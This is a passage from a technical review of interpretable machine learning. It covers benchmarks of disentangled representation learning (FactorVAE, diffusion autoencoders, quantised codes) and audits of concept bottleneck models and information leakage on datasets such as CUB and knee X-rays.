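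Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The best run of each method scored a perfect 1.00 on 3D Shapes, but across seeds both methods struggled to separate shape from scale. On dSprites, neither could reliably capture shape. Kim and Mnih blamed this partly on using continuous latent variables for a factor with only three values.

Kim and Mnih expected InfoGAN to do better here because it can use categorical codes. They tested a more stable version, InfoWGAN-GP, with one three-way code and four continuous ones, and tried eleven weights for the information term. The scores were low, and the best run learned only scale, putting information about position into the categorical code that should have held shape. InfoGAN's success on MNIST did not carry over to this simpler-looking dataset, though Kim and Mnih warned that the method may be sensitive to network design, which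 they did not tune extensively.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also used their models to test how far such results depend on the method. They compared β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which pushes the covariances between latent variables towards zero. Training each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven datasets produced 12,600 models. Every model had the same convolutional network and optimiser, and ten latent variables. Repeating the work would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* reports that they computed over 150,000 scores.

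On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and penalty strengths matter more than the method, which holds if the effects of seeds and penalty strengths are added together. Penalty strength on its own added 22 percentage points, less than the method did, and that figure depends on which six strengths they had picked in advance.

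The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which is the more serious problem for anyone using these methods. On Cars3D, the scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and a run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. No method was consistently best across datasets and scores, including the two that penalise total correlation. This doesn't refute FactorVAE's better trade-off, because Kim and Mnih compared models with the same reconstruction error, while this comparison used only disentanglement scores.

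The researchers also could not find a way to pick the good runs without labels. No rule for setting the penalty worked for every dataset. Good settings carried over between dSprites and its coloured version, but not between other pairs of datasets.

They also objected to the common practice of choosing settings by their disentanglement scores. Anyone with enough labels to compute the scores could have trained on those labels, and should compare their model with supervised methods. A high score for one setting and seed proves that a good model exists, but doesn't help anyone find it on new data. The same applies to the FactorVAE curves above, since we know γ = 40 was a good choice on dSprites only because we have the factor labels.

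### Side information and quantised codes

Later researchers changed the information given to the model or the form its latent code can take. Łazęcka and Szczurek write that many successful methods now use weak supervision, such as grouped images, the order of video frames, or pairs of images that share some factors.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues tested the use of known actions as side information on artificial data with four factors. The outcome of action 1 depended on factors 1 and 2, and the outcome of action 2 depended on factors 2, 3 and 4. One encoder took the observation as input and set the mean of each of six latent variables. Another took only the action as input and set how noisy each variable was, so the network could switch off variables irrelevant to that action.

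The network kept four variables, and one of them followed factor 2 alone. Under the paper's theorem, the model must separate this factor because both actions depend on it. The MIG for factor 2 over 20 runs was close to the maximum and well above that of several VAE variants, two of which used β-TCVAE's penalty. The scores for the other three factors were much lower. Side information improved the code only where it distinguished one factor from the rest.

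Latent quantisation, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits each latent variable to a small set of values. The allowed codes form a grid. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees would move most of them off the grid, so the model can't blend its variables by rotation as an ordinary VAE can.

Other mixtures remain possible. If the ten wall colours and ten floor colours in 3D Shapes are numbered from 0 to 9, one variable can store the wall colour and another the last digit of wall plus floor. The two variables are independent and fit the grid, but the second doesn't identify the floor colour without the first. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines quantised variables with FactorVAE's total correlation penalty, which is estimated using shuffled codes. In this example the total correlation is already zero, so the penalty would not help. Any preference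 for the simpler code, with one colour per variable, has to come from the network or the rest of its training.

Quantisation need not make reconstruction worse if each variable has enough values. Six variables with 15 values each allow 11.4 million codes, far more than the 480,000 images in 3D Shapes. Ten values each would still allow a million codes, but one variable could no longer represent all 15 orientations. The model would have to record orientation less precisely or spread it over two variables, which would make the code harder to read.

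### Diffusion autoencoders

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder that summarises the original image in a short code, which the decoder uses as it removes the noise. The decoder can produce sharp images even though the code is short, so researchers hoped this design would reduce the trade-off between interpretable codes and good reconstructions.

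Rasal and colleagues studied diffusion autoencoders whose encoder outputs a short list of numbers, usually ten. A small network converts each number separately into a vector that the decoder uses. Diffusion runs on a compressed version of the image from a separate, pretrained autoencoder. The training loss has no term that directly rewards disentanglement.

They trained a small version on 3D Shapes 25 times, once for each combination of five sets of starting weights and five random sequences of noise levels. Throughout training, they measured DCI disentanglement, the FactorVAE score, MIG and LPIPS, a perceptual reconstruction error.

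All 25 runs ended with similar reconstructions. In 13 of them, reconstruction improved first and was close to its final quality after 576,000 of the 3 million training images, while disentanglement lagged behind. In the other 12, reconstruction and disentanglement both improved gradually, and the final code was more disentangled than in the first 13. The correlation between disentanglement at 576,000 images and at the end of training was between 0.52 and 0.83, depending on the score.

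The evidence that runs differ in disentanglement is stronger than the evidence that they fall into two groups. When Rasal and colleagues trained the image-compressing autoencoder for 150,000 steps instead of 30,000, a single continuous group fitted the runs better than two, but final DCI disentanglement still ranged from 0.63 to 0.95.

They proposed two causes. The first is the decoder's skip connections, which carry fine detail from its early layers directly to its late ones. If these connections let the decoder reconstruct well without relying much on the code, training is less likely to organise the code. The second is the mix of noise levels used early in training.

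Their method, SteeringDRL, addresses both. It puts a gate on each shortcut, and each gate starts almost closed and can open during training. It also begins with a limited range of noise levels, leaving out the noisiest and cleanest images, and widens the range over the first 32,000 steps. The table gives averages over ten runs on 3D Shapes with a larger decoder. The "spread" is the standard deviation between runs, averaged over the three disentanglement scores.

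| Model | LPIPS | DCI | FactorVAE score | MIG | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (EncDiff) | 0.0025 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.093 |
| Baseline with a new loss weighting | 0.0020 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.078 |
| New weighting, no skip connections | 0.1573 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.083 |
| SteeringDRL | 0.0005 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.039 |

SteeringDRL improved on the baseline in both reconstruction and disentanglement. But most of the rise in disentanglement came from the new loss weighting, which changes how much each noise level counts. With that change alone, the three scores averaged 0.77, slightly above SteeringDRL's 0.76. SteeringDRL's clearest gain over the reweighted baseline is that it halves the spread between runs. This matters because someone without labels can't tell a good run from a bad one, and so is better off with a method whose runs are similar.

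Removing skip connections raised MIG slightly but lowered the other two scores and made reconstruction error almost 80 times larger. In another test, Rasal and colleagues trained the small model only on very noisy images. LPIPS rose from 0.0017 to 0.2975 while DCI disentanglement stayed at 0.74, so worse reconstruction did not by itself make the code more interpretable.

Reconstruction quality also could not be used to choose the noise schedule. Six schedules all reached an LPIPS of 0.0005, but their average disentanglement ranged from 0.70 to 0.76. Rasal and colleagues used the same schedule for three datasets. With ten latent numbers, it raised DCI disentanglement on Cars3D from 0.21 to 0.53. On MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered images of a robot arm, it did not improve disentanglement (0.60 against 0.63). They suggest that new settings may need fresh tuning, and that a reliable label-free measure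 would help.

### What disentanglement bought in later tasks

Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement did not reliably help models learn new tasks from fewer examples, one of the expected benefits researchers have often used to justify it. They cautioned that even where more disentangled codes gave classifiers higher accuracy, the disentanglement scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, which would help a classifier whether or not the code was disentangled.

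They also questioned whether disentanglement explained the good results other groups had achieved with β-VAE codes in reinforcement learning and other tasks. They named fairness as a promising area for showing a concrete benefit, but did not test this.

Any benefit also depends on the task. Chen, Duan and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an image has an even or odd number of red pixels. Separate variables for hairstyle and eye colour would not help with that.

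Rasal and colleagues report some of the more encouraging results on new combinations. They adapted their method, SteeringDRL, to ClevrTex, a synthetic set of scenes with several textured objects, using a code with a separate part for each object. They composed new scenes by mixing parts of the codes from different images, and measured how far the results were from real ones with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. SteeringDRL's FID was 26.7, against 43.0 for the comparable baseline, SlotDiffusion. Its reconstructions were also slightly better, so the more separable code did not reduce accuracy in this test. The test recombined whole objects, so it doesn't show that a model can handle other new combinations, such as a colour it has never seen on a particular shape.

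Muñoz-Gil and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated quantum measurements. They trained the model on one measurement at a time, then gave the action encoder weighted mixtures of two to four measurements. The encoder activated the right latent variables for each mixture. However, the mixtures don't correspond to physical measurements, so there were no correct outcomes to check the model's predictions against.

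Łazęcka and Szczurek review studies with correlated factors, in which independence penalties kept models from reaching the best likelihood or discarded information that later predictions needed. Some newer methods impose weaker constraints. One requires only that every combination of latent values remain possible, even if some are rare. Another requires the variables to be independent only conditional on the known attributes.

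### From synthetic images to photographs

Kim and Mnih acknowledged that their definition of disentanglement suits synthetic data better than most realistic data, because it does not allow correlations or hierarchies among factors. Hair colour is an example of a hierarchical factor, since it has no value for a bald person. They had no factor values for scoring disentanglement on images of chairs, rendered faces and photographs of celebrities. They showed that FactorVAE reconstructed these images better than β-VAE, but they could assess disentanglement only through traversals, which they said give little information about how reliable the method is.

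Researchers who know every factor in a simulation may still not know which ones a model should find. In simulated physics experiments, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues varied an object's mass and charge and trained a model to predict its path after a collision and in an electric field. One latent variable encoded mass, and the other encoded the ratio of charge to mass, because that ratio alone determines the path in the field. A score based on mass and charge would penalize this representation, although a physicist could easily interpret it. When the researchers added a magnetic field that affected both experiments, the two variables encoded mixtures of mass and charge.

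The object-based version of SteeringDRL is a rare case of a method tested on both synthetic scenes and photographs. Rasal and colleagues measured the percentage overlap between each part of the code and the outline of a real object. On ClevrTex, SteeringDRL scored 68 and SlotDiffusion 56. On the photographs of Pascal VOC, the scores were 44.5 and 43.2, and the reconstructions were still poor. In a preliminary test on COCO, another set of photographs, the two methods scored level after 100,000 training steps. The Pascal VOC experiments started from a pretrained vision network and the ClevrTex ones did not, so the type of image may not be the only reason that SteeringDRL's advantage shrank. Overlap with outlines also tests only whether a model separates one object from another. Nobody has labelled colour and lighting in the photographs, so these experiments can't show whether the model separates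 an object's colour from the light falling on it.

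## Benchmarks of classifiers that predict through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models train on images labelled with both concepts, such as wing colour, and the final answer. Researchers can therefore measure a model's accuracy on both, and compare its answers with those of an unrestricted network.

### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds a model from two functions. The first, g, maps an image x to k concept scores, and the second, f, maps those scores to an answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f receives no information about the image beyond the k scores. Earlier versions of this design, from around 2009, were less accurate than ordinary neural networks, which led people to believe that using concepts makes a model less accurate.

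Training needs a concept label c_j for each concept as well as the correct answer y. A task loss L_Y penalises wrong answers and a concept loss L_C penalises wrong concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Independent training** fits g to predict concepts from images and f to predict answers from the true concept labels. The two meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions instead.
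- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predicted scores, so f can adjust to g's mistakes.
- **Joint training** fits both functions at once by minimising a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\min_{f,g}\;\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

Joint training approaches ordinary network training as λ goes to zero, and sequential training as λ goes to infinity. Only joint training lets the task loss change g, and therefore what the concept scores represent.

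### Birds and knees

The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, often inconsistently. One might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photograph the majority label for its species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species have.

The other task was grading arthritis on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The ten concepts are graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use findings like these to assign the grade, so this task suits a concept model unusually well.

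The table gives errors on test images, measured as root mean square error (RMSE) for the X-rays. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues fitted linear predictors, called probes, to its internal activations.

| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
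| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Unrestricted | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Unrestricted, also trained to predict concepts | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

Koh and colleagues reported no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. The X-ray results fit that conclusion better than the bird results. On birds, the error rates of the independent and sequential models were between six and seven percentage points higher than that of the unrestricted network, and joint training closed about two thirds of the gap.

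The network in the last row had the same concept labels during training but no bottleneck, and it achieved most of the same improvement on X-rays. Its advantage over the plain network comes from the extra labels. Compared with this fairer baseline, the bottleneck made no clear difference on X-rays and performed 3.7 points worse on birds.

The error rates for the bird concepts are misleadingly low because only about one concept label in ten is "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The F1 score, which measures only how well a model finds the "yes" labels, was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe.

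### Correcting concepts at test time

Because f takes only the concept scores as input, a person can overwrite a wrong score and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and picked the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups.

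A design chosen only for accuracy can be harder to correct. Independent training gave the lowest error when all ten X-ray concepts were corrected, though not before correction, because its f had learned from true concept labels. When the researchers reduced λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint X-ray model, supplying the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse. On birds, converting the joint model's scores to probabilities before passing them to f raised its error from 19.9% to 22.4% but made corrections work better.

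These simulated corrections probably overstate what an expert could achieve. The bird labels describe the species rather than the photograph, so each correction reveals something about the correct species. The X-ray labels have a similar problem, because radiologists recorded most of the findings only for patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. The simulation also excludes the mistakes that real users make.

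### Self-explaining networks and prototype networks

The self-explaining neural network, which Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, builds interpretability into a classifier without concept labels. It learns its own concepts, gives each one a relevance weight that can vary from image to image, and adds up the weighted concepts to make a prediction. Extra training terms encourage the concepts to differ from one another and the explanation to change smoothly, but a person must still work out what each concept means.

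Koh and colleagues used the knee X-rays to train a network to favor diversity and smoothness, then probed it for the radiologists' concepts. The probes' error was 0.676, almost the same as for an ordinary network. Diversity and smoothness were not enough to make the network learn those concepts.

A prototype network bases its prediction on how similar parts of an image are to typical parts it learned from the training images. It might classify a bird by matching its head to the head of a bird in another photograph. The explanation is an example rather than a named attribute, so the reader has to judge whether the heads match in colour, shape or something else.

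### Where an accuracy gap comes from

Missing concepts limit accuracy, as in the example of the two gulls, and so does an f that is too simple, as in the exclusive-or example. In practice, g may also predict the concepts badly. To separate these three causes, one can first train and test f on the true concepts. Any error that disappears came from g. If replacing a linear f with a flexible network removes more error, f was too simple. With enough training data, the remaining error comes from missing concepts.

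An error rate of 3.4% over 112 bird concepts means an average of nearly four wrong concepts per photograph. If the mistakes were independent of one another, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept right. The independent model still named 76% of the birds correctly. It can do this because most species differ from each other in many attributes.

Debot and Marra used two datasets that isolate different causes of lost accuracy. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, concepts such as "beard" do not contain enough information for the task. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. As with exclusive-or, the concepts determine the answer but a linear layer cannot compute it. Models with a linear final step needed a side channel to be accurate, but those with a neural network there could be accurate using the concepts alone, so the whole gap on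 this task came from the simplicity of the final step.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

The simplest remedy for missing concepts is to add some unlabelled units alongside the labelled concepts, which creates a side channel. Koh and colleagues pointed out that these units may also carry information about a labelled concept, in which case correcting that concept's score no longer corrects all the information about it that the model uses.

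Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, attached the extra capacity to the concepts themselves. For each concept, their network computes two lists of numbers from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

$$\hat c = p\,c^{+}+(1-p)\,c^{-}$$

If p is 0.1 and a person knows that the concept is present, they set p to 1, and the final layer receives only c⁺. During training, the method randomly replaces some values of p with the true labels, so the model learns to respond to such corrections.

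In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six yes-or-no concepts to sort CelebA images into 256 classes. Six such concepts allow only 64 descriptions, so if the classes were equally common, no model restricted to true concept values could exceed 25% accuracy. Their method uses embeddings, which are not subject to this limit. They report that it matched or beat ordinary networks across their tasks, and that corrections raised its accuracy more than they did for standard bottleneck models.

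Embeddings are not subject to the limit because c⁺ and c⁻ both depend on the image. Two photographs with identical concept labels can produce different values of c⁺, and the final layer can use the difference. Setting p to 1 does not remove this extra information, so Debot and Marra count the embeddings as a side channel.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on MNIST-Addition with a final network flexible enough not to need one. Penalising predictions that changed when the side channel was switched off reduced this reliance. A linear model that predicts whether a CelebA face is young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% accurate with it. With the penalty, the largest weights moved from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair, so this model could rely much more on its concepts with almost no loss of accuracy.

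### Concepts from language and vision-language models

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of photographs is expensive. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided it in four steps:

1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, things often seen near it and broader categories it belongs to. Remove phrases that are too long, nearly repeat a class name or duplicate another phrase.
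2. Score every training image against every remaining phrase with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
3. Take an existing image network and learn weighted sums of its features that follow the CLIP scores. Drop any concept that the sums follow poorly.
4. Train a linear final layer that uses only 25 to 35 concepts, on average, for each class.

The table compares the result with the original network and with a version of it that has an equally sparse final layer but no concepts.

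| Dataset | Original network | Sparse, no concepts | Label-free concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The concept models lost between 2.4 and 5.0 points of accuracy. On CUB and ImageNet, most of the loss came from the concepts, since sparsity alone lowered accuracy by less than two points. On the other three datasets, the concept model was more accurate than the sparse network without concepts, so concept scores were more useful than the network's own features when the model could use only a few inputs.

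Choosing concepts with the task in mind may not matter much. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in CLIP's internal representation, then names them. Linear classifiers built on these concepts almost always beat earlier label-free methods on four datasets, although the earlier methods chose their concepts for each task.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) offers a less favorable explanation for such results. If the concept scores are W_c h, where h is the list of image features, and the final layer multiplies them by W_f, the prediction is W_f W_c h. The two matrices combine into one, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier. The label-free ImageNet model computes 4,505 concept scores from its network's 2,048 features, which is enough to preserve all the information in them.

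Tapli and colleagues tested whether the choice of concepts affects accuracy by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters. Linear concept models still exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the researchers added a nonlinear step between the features and the concept scores, the choice of concepts did matter, and random strings reduced accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points. However, the nonlinear step also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts.

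### Distillation from an opaque teacher

Tapli and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs, to recover some of that accuracy. The second model, called the teacher, is a linear classifier trained directly on the image features. For a photograph of a lemon, it might assign a probability of 70% to "lemon" and 25% to "orange", which contains more information than the label "lemon" alone. The concept model's final layer is trained on both the correct labels and the teacher's outputs.

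| Dataset | Concept model | With distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Distillation closed about 35% of the gap on ImageNet100 and 13% on Places365. It changes only the final layer, since the concept scores are already fixed. Part of the original gap must therefore have come from how that layer was trained, rather than from a limit on what the concepts can predict. The rest could come from any of the three causes.

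The choice of pretrained networks made a larger difference. On ImageNet100, the concept model scored 85.56% with a ResNet image network and the vision-language model SAIL, 5.7 points below its teacher. With a newer image network, Perception Encoder, and the vision-language model SigLIP, it scored 96.14%, 0.4 points below its teacher. Tapli and colleagues also report 92.50% on CIFAR-100, against 65.13% for Oikarinen and colleagues, but the two models use different image networks, so these scores are a poor basis for comparing the methods.

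Tapli and colleagues caution that distilled models still need checks for leakage.

### An information penalty that raised accuracy

The remedies so far all give the model more information or better training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a restriction, with the aim of reducing leakage. Its loss is the usual task and concept losses plus β I(X;C), the information bottleneck's compression penalty applied to the concept scores C.

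They tested two versions of the penalty on six families of concept model and three datasets: CUB, AwA2 (animals) and aPY (everyday objects). The table shows class accuracy before and after adding the version that estimates mutual information directly. "Soft" models pass on concept scores, and "hard" ones yes-or-no values. ProbCBM predicts a distribution for each concept, IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained to respond well to corrections, and AR-CBM predicts concepts one after another.

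| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.6% | 87.6 → 87.4% | 79.7 → 86.0% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 69.1% | 83.6 → 83.4% | – |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 → 73.4% | 88.0 → 88.3% | 86.3 → 86.8% |
| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.3% | 88.4 → 88.6% | 86.9 → 87.7% |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.4% | 88.4 → 87.9% | 87.3 → 87.9% |
| Unrestricted | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

Galliamov and colleagues' claim that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the plain ones holds on CUB but not on AwA2, where seven of the fourteen penalised models were less accurate than their plain versions. On aPY, some penalised models beat the unrestricted network, but IntCEM and AR-CBM beat it even without the penalty.

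A restriction can raise accuracy by reducing estimation error, as the one-attribute rule did when training examples were few. Koh and colleagues worked this out for a linear model with d inputs, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer. With many training examples, the avoidable error of an independently trained bottleneck, as a share of an unrestricted model's, is at most

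$$\frac{\tfrac{k}{d}\,\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, this is 0.10. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5. The analysis assumes the concepts are sufficient for the task. It fits the X-ray results, where a sequential bottleneck model needed about a quarter of the data to match the unrestricted network.

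A bottleneck can also reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading clues. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The unrestricted network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck model in 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to any one background than a species is.

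Galliamov and colleagues argue similarly for their penalty and prove that it tightens a bound on the error on new data when β is small enough. Their measurements do not fully support this explanation. In some cases the penalised models' concept scores contained more information about the image than the plain models' scores did, so stronger compression cannot explain the higher accuracy there. The researchers suggest that plain models discard useful information along with the rest, and that their method keeps more of what predicts the label.

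It is unclear why a penalty on information would have that effect. Some of the gain might come from the probabilistic encoder, which the penalised models use but the plain versions of some families lack. A comparison of six values of β gave no clear evidence that accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. Training the same encoder with β at zero would help separate the effect of the encoder from that of the penalty.

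The gains are also small compared with the differences between research groups' results. On CUB, Koh and colleagues' joint model was 2.4 points less accurate than their unrestricted network. For Galliamov and colleagues, the gap was 21.1 points, of which the penalty recovered about two. The accuracy gap on this dataset depends heavily on each group's networks and training settings.

### Accurate answers from inaccurate concepts

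When a model with a concept layer and an unrestricted model use the same underlying network, benchmark accuracy can show that the first predicts nearly as well as the second on new images of the same kind. But the results with random strings on ImageNet100 show that accuracy cannot establish whether the model used the concepts' meanings to reach its answers.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) found the same problem with real concept names. They used CLIP to score CUB photographs for the dataset's 312 original attributes and compared the scores with the labels for each photograph. CLIP scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers built on these scores still identified up to 83.2% of the birds correctly.

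Choosing a classifier by accuracy alone can favour one whose explanations are mostly wrong. One of these classifiers had an accuracy of 76.6% but used about 50 attributes per photograph, of which only seven or eight were labelled as present. A model trained on the attribute labels was less accurate, at 69.6%, but used about 12 attributes per photograph, and roughly half of them were correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 bird concepts as a complete description of the task, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the true concept labels reach only about 37% accuracy. Published concept models typically exceed 70%, so they must be using information beyond those labels.

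## Audits of where concept models get their accuracy

The extra information that concept models use on CUB may be inside the concept scores or bypass them. Neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy shows which, so several groups have built tests to find out.

### How a concept score can encode the class

Suppose four species are equally common, and A and B have curved beaks while C and D do not. The true label for "curved beak" carries one bit of information about the species, so a model given only this label can classify at most half of the birds correctly. Suppose a network instead outputs a curved-beak score of 0.95 for species A, 0.80 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. Every score rounds to the correct label, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has a different score, so a flexible enough final layer can classify every bird correctly.

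Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes this as task leakage. It occurs when a concept score ĉ carries more information about the answer y than the true concept label c does:

$$I(\hat c;y)>I(c;y)$$

In the example, the left side is 2 bits and the right side is 1. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score for one concept contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true label does, as it could if the beak score depended on wing colour. Real scores are continuous, so these quantities have to be estimated. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) both develop measures based on information theory.

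Leakage can also cause a model to predict the wrong species after a person corrects a concept score. Suppose a branch hides the beak of a species-B bird, and the network outputs 0.20 for "curved beak". A person who knows that the beak is curved raises the score to 1. The final layer has learned that values near 0.95 mean species A, so it predicts species A.

### The first tests

According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in jointly trained models in 2021. They also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, and found examples where the scores for wing pattern or leg colour depended on the whole bird.

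Leakage is perhaps unsurprising in joint training, where the task loss shapes the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that soft scores (values between yes and no) contain unwanted information more generally, even in sequential training, where the network learns its concepts before training on the task begins. For example, a network that has learned "wingspan over 20 cm" might give 0.73 to a bird with a 22 cm wingspan and 0.98 to one with a 28 cm wingspan. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but the final layer can use the difference to tell a small species from a large one.

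Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez responded in 2022 with models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts and use a side channel to recover some of the lost accuracy. Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes any information held in their decimals, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that yes-or-no concepts irrelevant to the task can still leak information. Eight arbitrary yes-or-no scores can form 256 patterns, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own.

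A cruder test replaces the concepts with nonsense. Tapli and colleagues trained linear models on random strings and on terms from Roman law, and accuracy held up equally well with both.

### Concept labels that identify the species

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared the usual majority labels for each species with the labels a single crowdworker gave each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels workers were certain about raises agreement to just 84%, so unsure workers explain little of the mismatch. Some features are out of view, males and females may have different plumage, and some workers marked features of body parts that the photograph doesn't show.

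If the workers were right, a network that reported exactly what each photograph shows would score about 82% against the species labels. The audited models scored about 95%, so they must often predict what is typical of a species, whether or not it is visible. A network could reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species first and looking up its concepts in a table.

The researchers then gave three kinds of classifier only the workers' labels for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, named 37.5% of the test birds correctly. A concept model can legitimately score higher, because some of the classifier's errors come from mistaken labels, and an image network can detect gradations that a yes-or-no label can't express, such as the exact shade of a red wing. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat about 37% as the middle of a reference range. A concept model with 45% accuracy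 may be using this kind of visual detail, but accuracies above 70% need a closer look.

### Information inside and around the scores

They trained a joint bottleneck model and a concept embedding model on each set of labels. They then fitted linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone, the same scores rounded to yes or no, or the internal embeddings. The table shows species accuracy.

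| Concept labels | Model | Own answer | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By species | Bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| By species | Embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| By photograph | Bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| By photograph | Embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-photograph labels, the embedding model was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the probe trained on its scores. The probe trained on its embeddings closed the gap, so the missing information was in the embeddings, which someone reading only the scores doesn't see. The bottleneck model's gaps are much smaller, and may arise partly because its final layer was trained together with the network, whereas the probe was trained afterwards.

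Rounding barely affected the models trained on species labels, so a test that looked for leakage only in the decimals would find almost none. Yet the rounded scores still identified about 69% of the birds, because a list of typical concepts often matches a single species. Even the bottleneck model trained on labels for individual photographs was still 52.1% accurate after rounding, so its yes-or-no predictions contained more information about the species than the workers' yes-or-no labels did.

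The next experiment, by Saralajew and colleagues, tested how species information gets into the concept scores. They built a series of models that classified photographs using only a linear probe on these scores, and varied how much of the photograph could affect each score. In a ResNet50, most or all of the photograph can affect a score. In a BagNet, each feature depends on one small square patch, and a concept's score comes from the patch that matches it best.

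| Area available to a score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting each score to a 33-pixel patch lowered species accuracy by 29 points. Training this model jointly on the species task then raised the accuracy recoverable from its scores to 55%, but concept accuracy fell to 70.6% because the task loss pushed the scores away from their stated meanings.

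Some of the 29 points may not have been leakage. A small patch can't show a whole wing pattern or body shape, so using small patches also removed some legitimate evidence, as the lower concept accuracy suggests. Switching networks may also change more than the patch size, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### Hiding the evidence for a concept

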